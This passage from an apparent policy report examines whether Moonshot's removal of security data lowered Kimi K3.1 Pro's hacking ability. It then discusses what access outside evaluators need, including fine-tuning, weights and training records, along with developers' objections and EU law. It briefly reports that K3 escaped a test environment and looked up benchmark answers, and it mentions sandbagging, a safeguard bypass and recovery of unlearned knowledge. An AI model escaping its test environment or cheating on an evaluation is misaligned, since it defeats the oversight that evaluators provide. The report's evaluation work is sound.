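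How much K3.1 Pro inherited from K3 depends on where Moonshot restarted training. If Moonshot went back to the base model and repeated mid-training on the reduced data, K3.1 Pro was not trained on the security material at that stage. If Moonshot added the new training on top of the finished K3, K3.1 Pro also inherited anything K3 learned in its own mid-training. Moonshot's phrase "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" suggests the second, but Park thinks the removal of security material from mid-training means K3.1 Pro is more than K3 with extra reinforcement learning.

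Removing hazardous data late in training can keep a model from learning more about a subject or practicing what it knows. It doesn't delete what the model has already learned, although the model may forget some of what later training never revisits. K3.1 Pro is therefore not *filtered* in the sense that the *Deep Ignorance* models are, since their developers filtered the data at every stage of training. Those models' resistance to fine-tuning is no evidence that K3.1 Pro would resist it too.

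The rise from 33.3% to 81.0% resembles the result of an uncontrolled benign fine-tuning test. Moonshot gave a model a large amount of training from which it had tried to remove security content, and the model's score on a hacking test more than doubled. K3 may have already known much of what it needed and learned to use it. The general coding tasks may also have taught skills that are useful for both programming and hacking, such as tracing how a program handles memory. Or the removal may have missed a lot of security material. Outsiders can't check this last possibility because, as Maier points out, the announcement contains no information about the training data.

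Whichever explanation is right, the result weakens the distillation account of K3's scores. If K3 had lacked most of the necessary knowledge, thoroughly removing security data should have left its successor far below 81%.

### While only the hosted model existed

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and developer interface from 23 October but did not release the weights until early November. In the meantime, outsiders could send it tasks and score the results, as the testing company Artificial Analysis did. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports the company's scores. The table compares them with Moonshot's own, all in percent.

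| Test | Tester | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Build without the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard | Moonshot | 33.3 | 81.0 | 90.5 |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Artificial Analysis | 58 | 95 | not tested |
| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 41 | 64 | not tested |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computer tasks) | Artificial Analysis | 13 | 67 | not tested |

Moonshot said that it had removed certain data, that this had lowered the score, and that the model remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It did not say that the model was unable to hack, a claim these results would have refuted. Outside evaluators could use queries to test the third claim, at least roughly, but not the first two, because nobody outside the company had the unfiltered build for comparison.

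Predicting K3.1 Pro's hacking score from its general ability would not have helped much either. Such predictions can easily be 13 points too high or too low, and the effect Moonshot reported is 9.5 points. The model's general ability had also risen sharply, with its Terminal-Bench score up 54 points. Exploit tasks require the same patience with tools and failed attempts, so a large rise in hacking scores was to be expected with or without security data.

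The models' ranking also depended on the test. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test, possibly by a single task, but seven points above an October version of the DeepSeek model on the Cyber Index. An outsider would have had trouble telling even which of the two was better at hacking.

Constantin notes that K3 had escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online, so testers also needed to check its successor's logs for the same behaviour.

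### After the release of the weights

In early November, Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives the size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. At one byte per weight, loading the model takes about 2.8 terabytes of memory, or at least 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Full fine-tuning takes several times as much memory. These requirements rule out most university groups but not a government institute.

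Access to weights helps largely by allowing a more thorough search for hidden knowledge, and nobody disputes that this model has plenty. Tests that recover knowledge from unlearned models could still show whether Moonshot suppressed anything in addition to removing data. But the released weights aren't enough to isolate the effect of the removal, because outsiders can compare K3.1 Pro only with K3, which differs in far more than the security data, and not with the build that scored 90.5%.

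The UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June. The new ranges have stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, and K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to reach this level on them. Neither model completed the hardest range. These results can't be compared directly with K3's 17 steps in July because the ranges are new.

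AISI also found that K3.1 Pro did not refuse in these tests, so refusals are unlikely to have lowered its results. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model's refusals of harmful requests are not robust.

The December results are better evidence of whether Moonshot met its stated aim than of whether its filtering worked. The company said it did not want open weights to advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and a model on a par with a closed one from four months earlier is consistent with that. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, and it now judges that this gap has broadly held. A very effective removal should have widened the gap. But a gap in months is a crude measure of a 9.5-point effect, and the gap might have narrowed without the removal.

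### The missing fine-tuning comparison

By Moonshot's measure, removing the data modestly lowered the model's skill at writing exploits, and outside tests confirm that much of that skill remains. It is still uncertain whether the missing data caused the drop, and nobody outside Moonshot can say how much further training would be needed to reverse it.

Moonshot could help settle both questions by lending an evaluator the unfiltered build, under the same security as any other dangerous model. The evaluator would give both builds identical further training, first on ordinary programming with no security content and then on increasing amounts of security material. After each step, the evaluator would test both builds on security flaws disclosed after they had finished training, so that neither build's training data could have included them.

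If the gap closed after fine-tuning on ordinary programming alone, the released model already had the knowledge it needed and lacked only practice. If it closed only with security material, the amount required would measure how durable the reduction was. For example, using invented numbers, if the model caught up after 50 security tasks, almost anyone able to fine-tune a model of this size could undo Moonshot's work in an afternoon. If it needed 50,000, the removal would be a real obstacle for most people.

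This would show how easily the gap closes, but finding the cause of the original drop would take a separate experiment. Two large training runs can end with somewhat different skills even on the same data. Removing the security tasks also left the model with fewer tasks overall, unless Moonshot replaced them. Moonshot could train several smaller pairs with different random seeds, and add to each pair a third model with an equal amount of unrelated data removed. If only the models without security data did worse at hacking, that would be strong evidence that removing the data caused the drop.

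Outsiders can do part of this without Moonshot by fine-tuning the released weights and recording how quickly hacking scores rise, with K3 as a rough comparison. Public tests leave little room for scores to rise because K3.1 Pro already gets 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, so AISI's hardest range would be more useful. Outsiders also wouldn't know what score counts as full recovery, because the 90.5% comes from a test that only Moonshot can run.

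As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published either version of the fine-tuning comparison. The result may matter little to someone who wants to misuse the model, because the downloaded weights already solve about four in five of Moonshot's exploit tasks. It matters more to other developers deciding whether removing data this late in training is worth the effort.

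## Access arrangements for safety institutes and other evaluators

Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune Kimi K3.1 Pro or inspect its weights. For a closed model, the developer decides which tests outsiders can run, on which version and for how long.

### What evaluators get in practice

Most outside evaluators send prompts to a model for a short time before its release. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden scheming, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public evaluation reports up to January 2026 and found that evaluators could often only query the model, sometimes with access to its written reasoning. They found no case of outsiders testing a closed model with white-box access.

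A week of access limits fine-tuning more than queries. Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on some facts and tests it on others, used six learning rates and two choices of held-out questions. Repeating it on the tested model and one comparison model takes 24 runs. If each run takes four hours (an invented figure) and the developer's service handles one at a time, the runs alone take four days. Testing with both quiz questions and running text doubles that to eight days.

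Evaluators also struggle to interpret results without information about the model. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, quotes the evaluation group METR on its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3. METR said that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI assured METR in a separate evaluation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but such an assurance contains no evidence that an evaluator can check.

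The government institutes have sometimes had more access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. This helped the institutes find ways around the safeguards, but it does little to show what a model knows. The two institutes' July 2026 hacking tests are more relevant, because the institutes ran the closed American models with external safeguards turned off.

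SecureBio, a private group that tests models for biological risks, asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning. It has tested several models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In its public reports, it states which versions it had and whether limited access kept it from assessing something important.

Fine-tuning access is harder to find in the public record. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's past offer of fine-tuning on custom data as a precedent, but none of their examples involves an institute using fine-tuning to look for removed knowledge in a closed model. They caution that companies may give more access than they disclose.

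Ordinary customers have sometimes been able to fine-tune closed models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) notes that many developers offered fine-tuning through their interfaces, although researchers often couldn't get base models. It also warns that developers may suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models.

### Queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur argue that auditors should always get at least query access, because a model's answers are direct evidence about the system, while code and documents are less conclusive. Auditors can use the same test on models built in different ways and repeat it cheaply after each update, and the developer doesn't have to reveal its methods or data. They accept that queries are not always enough, but they think auditors often don't need full access to the training process, because nobody can tailor large-scale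 audits to every system.

Direct evidence matters when evaluators test for hazardous knowledge. If a model without search tools correctly answers a virology question, the developer can hardly dispute that the model contained the knowledge. If the model answers only after fine-tuning, the developer can reply that the fine-tuning supplied it. Evaluators can answer this objection only by adding controls, which complicate the test.

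Another advantage of queries is that they test a hosted chatbot as people use it. This advantage doesn't extend to open weights or a fine-tuning service, whose users can do more than send prompts.

In their 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues are more worried about how weak audits affect oversight. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. For example, an unlearned model can fail WMDP-Bio but recover its score after training on ten harmless samples. They also fear that poor audits will give regulators false confidence and that today's practice of giving auditors only query access will become the norm.

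Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 claim to the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call this unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right about source code, that would not settle whether evaluators need access to fine-tuning or weights, because the code that runs a language model reveals very little about what the model has learned.

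The two positions are compatible, because Cen and Alur set a minimum level of access, while Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny. Queries are a reasonable first test of a claim that knowledge is missing, and they may be the only test needed if the model supplies that knowledge.

### Proposed standards for access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before. The table leaves out some items on internal evaluations and safeguards.

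| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, written reasoning, outside filters switched off | Minimal disclosure (mainly topics the developer excluded or left in) | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data without screening, answer probabilities, control over sampling | Same as AL1 | At least 20 business days |
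| AL3 | Activations and gradients, training with any loss function, direct access to the safety classifiers | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer selected and filtered them | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models with significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as when a release decision depends on the results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. Even AL1, which includes a helpful-only version of the model and four weeks of testing, gives more access than many evaluators have had.

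The levels are meant to make the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice more concrete. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's web page *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its rules for the most advanced models. Companies that sign the Code promise evaluators "adequate access", including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards. They promise relevant training data on the same condition. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

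Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged acceptable, or they have searched for evaluators and failed to appoint any. Signatories must not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without permission.

The words "as appropriate" give developers a lot of discretion, but another part of the Code requires evaluations to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The Code lists fine-tuning as a method of elicitation. Anyone seeking to misuse an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so testing such a model with prompts alone would not meet this standard.

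Evaluation organisations have written their own standard, AEF-1, through the AI Evaluator Forum. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune any model that users can fine-tune. The general requirement suits a claim about missing knowledge because the access it requires depends on what the evaluator is trying to find out. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither AEF-1 nor the Code describes concretely when each kind of access is necessary.

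The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers, supports outside assessments to confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise, but only "where appropriate", which commits its members to very little.

### The least access each claim needs

The three claims a developer might make need different access. In each case, refuting the claim takes less access than supporting it.

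| Claim | Least access that could refute it | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights lack the knowledge | Queries, if the model answers correctly | Unscreened fine-tuning of the model and a comparison model |
| The knowledge is missing because the developer filtered the data | Queries, if the model or an earlier checkpoint shows the removed knowledge | Filter records, a search of the training data, and evidence that this data produced the weights |
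| Restoring the knowledge takes a stated amount of data and computing | Fine-tuning, if the knowledge returns for less | Long fine-tuning runs on relevant text, using every method the claim covers |

A commercial fine-tuning service is enough to test the claim about resources only if it offers every training method the claim covers. A claim about what attackers could do with downloaded weights covers methods that few services offer, so an evaluator testing it needs the weights or a remote interface that lets her run any process on them.

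Charnock and colleagues designed their access levels for finding dangerous abilities, and the levels are less suited to testing claims that a model lacks knowledge. The main problem is that the claim being tested can determine how much access the evaluator gets. They suggest AL1, which allows only queries, for models that pose little risk, and a developer may say that its model poses little biological risk precisely because it filtered the training data. The evaluator would then have to check whether the knowledge is missing using only queries, which cannot confirm it.

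None of the levels includes an unfiltered twin or any other comparison model built for the purpose. AL1 provides checkpoints, but these are a good comparison only when the developer used unlearning. For a filtered model, an evaluator with AL2 access could produce learning curves but would have nothing to compare them with.

The levels also give evaluators little information about training data. AL2 provides no more of it than AL1, and the list for AL3 omits controlled searches of the dataset and estimates of how much dual-use material got past the filters. Both appear in the paper's longer list of things a developer could disclose, and both matter more than gradients for evaluating a filtering claim.

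Charnock and colleagues encourage developers to mix elements of different access levels. To check a filtering claim, an evaluator could ask for the AL1 versions of the model, unscreened fine-tuning of the released model and a comparison model, and a controlled search of the training data. She would not need to hold the weights, but she would need some evidence that the data she searched was the data the developer used.

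### Developers' objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held workshops on the security risks of such access with evaluators, AI companies and cybersecurity specialists. Google supported the work. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), rates the risks of different kinds of access to closed models. It covers private evaluators and independent researchers, not government regulators.

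Access that lets outsiders change a model, including by fine-tuning, is the riskiest kind in Hurel and colleagues' ratings, which they call indicative. They rate it high for tampering, bypassing safeguards, real-world misuse and access that continues after it should have ended. They rate even queries high for bypassing safeguards.

An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy of the model can't tamper with the one customers use, and Hurel and colleagues recommend this as a safeguard. The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss, because a successful test for hidden virology knowledge produces a model that answers virology questions. The developer should therefore keep the fine-tuned copy on its own servers and delete it after the test.

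Theft is a strong reason not to give evaluators copies of the weights. Meta sent an early Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Letting the researchers fine-tune the model through an interface would not have carried that risk.

Casper and colleagues note that an outsider may be able to reconstruct the weights from some outputs, such as the product of weights and activations, even if the weights stay on the developer's servers. They suggest letting developers object to specific requests and having someone else decide. Query access carries some risk too. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models.

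Trade secrets are a bigger concern for training records than for fine-tuning. Hurel and colleagues see a high risk that access to training data would help a competitor build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because developers regularly recruit researchers from competitors. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already manage similar risks in financial auditing.

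Arranging access takes staff time, which is especially hard to spare just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person for evaluators. Developers can also save evaluators work by sharing their fine-tuning code and settings, which Casper and colleagues say can take weeks or months to get right. The evaluator should still check that those settings teach the model new facts.

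Filtering hazardous training data creates its own security problem, because the documents that a good biology filter removes form a ready-made collection of papers on dangerous biology. An evaluator who wants to measure what the filter missed may need to search that collection. The developer could let vetted staff run searches that return counts and short extracts, without letting them download the documents. Relearning tests need some of the same papers, so they require similar precautions.

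*Position* (2025), by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, describes the information that evaluators and developers may want to keep from each other, including which tests the evaluator is running. If an evaluator uploads held-out questions to a developer's service, the developer could train its next model to fail them. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on them with scores on its other tasks. It also forbids developers to train on its evaluations.

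### Which secure methods already work

Fine-tuning on a developer's servers is the best-established arrangement. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its own interface and GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, so companies can already offer it without giving anyone the weights. Evaluators need a version that doesn't screen the training data or add safety examples to it, and they need the same service for a comparison model. Providing this takes permission, security checks and staff time more than new technology.

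Remote interfaces that let an evaluator run any white-box test are less mature. In 2024, Casper and colleagues described designing such interfaces as an open research problem. In one proposal, evaluators develop their tests with full access to a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real model. This protects the weights, but the evaluator may need to revise the tests several times if the real model behaves differently from the mock one.

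Working on the developer's premises avoids many of these design problems. It also suits very large models, because few evaluators own the hardware to run them. Travel and supervision make it expensive, however. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. This example shows that inspectors can work inside sensitive sites, but not that white-box tests of a frontier model would go smoothly.

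*Secure enclaves* are protected areas of a computer that hide data and programs even from the machine's operator. In principle, an evaluator could use one to test the weights without seeing them, while keeping her questions secret from the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

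For most claims about missing knowledge, hosted fine-tuning is the most practical kind of access to request. For tests that need the weights, working on site is more realistic than using enclaves, at least until enclaves improve.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has the clearest legal power to demand deeper access. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine providers that fail to give access. A regulation with the detailed rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

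Under Article 2 of that regulation, the Commission's request may cover programming interfaces, internal access, source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and the number of requests the system can handle, which should stop a provider from obstructing an evaluation with tight rate limits.

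This is an explicit legal route to the weights, but whether it covers fine-tuning is less clear. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the March 2026 draft included access to "inspect and modify", which could cover fine-tuning. In practice, evaluators with the weights and suitable computers can fine-tune a model unless the Commission's decision limits what they may do.

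Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the draft's provisions on access to weights and on switching off logs that providers could use to track the tests. He asked the Commission to add a right to model versions without safety mitigations. The draft set no evaluation period, so he also asked for enough time for complex evaluations. Evaluators who have the weights can remove refusals themselves, so they have less need for a version without mitigations when they test a claim about missing knowledge.

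Checking a filtering claim also requires training records. Article 2 concerns access to models, so the Commission might need to make a separate request for information to get those records.

In the United States, the arrangements remain formally voluntary. Hurel and colleagues say CAISI tests models before release and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers. These agreements could include fine-tuning or weights, but they give CAISI no right to demand either from a developer that refuses. UK AISI also has no regulation to enforce, as the chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter observed in 2025. The EU's new power belongs to the Commission, which can appoint independent experts to help it. This power gives no right of access to the British and American institutes or to university groups working on their own.
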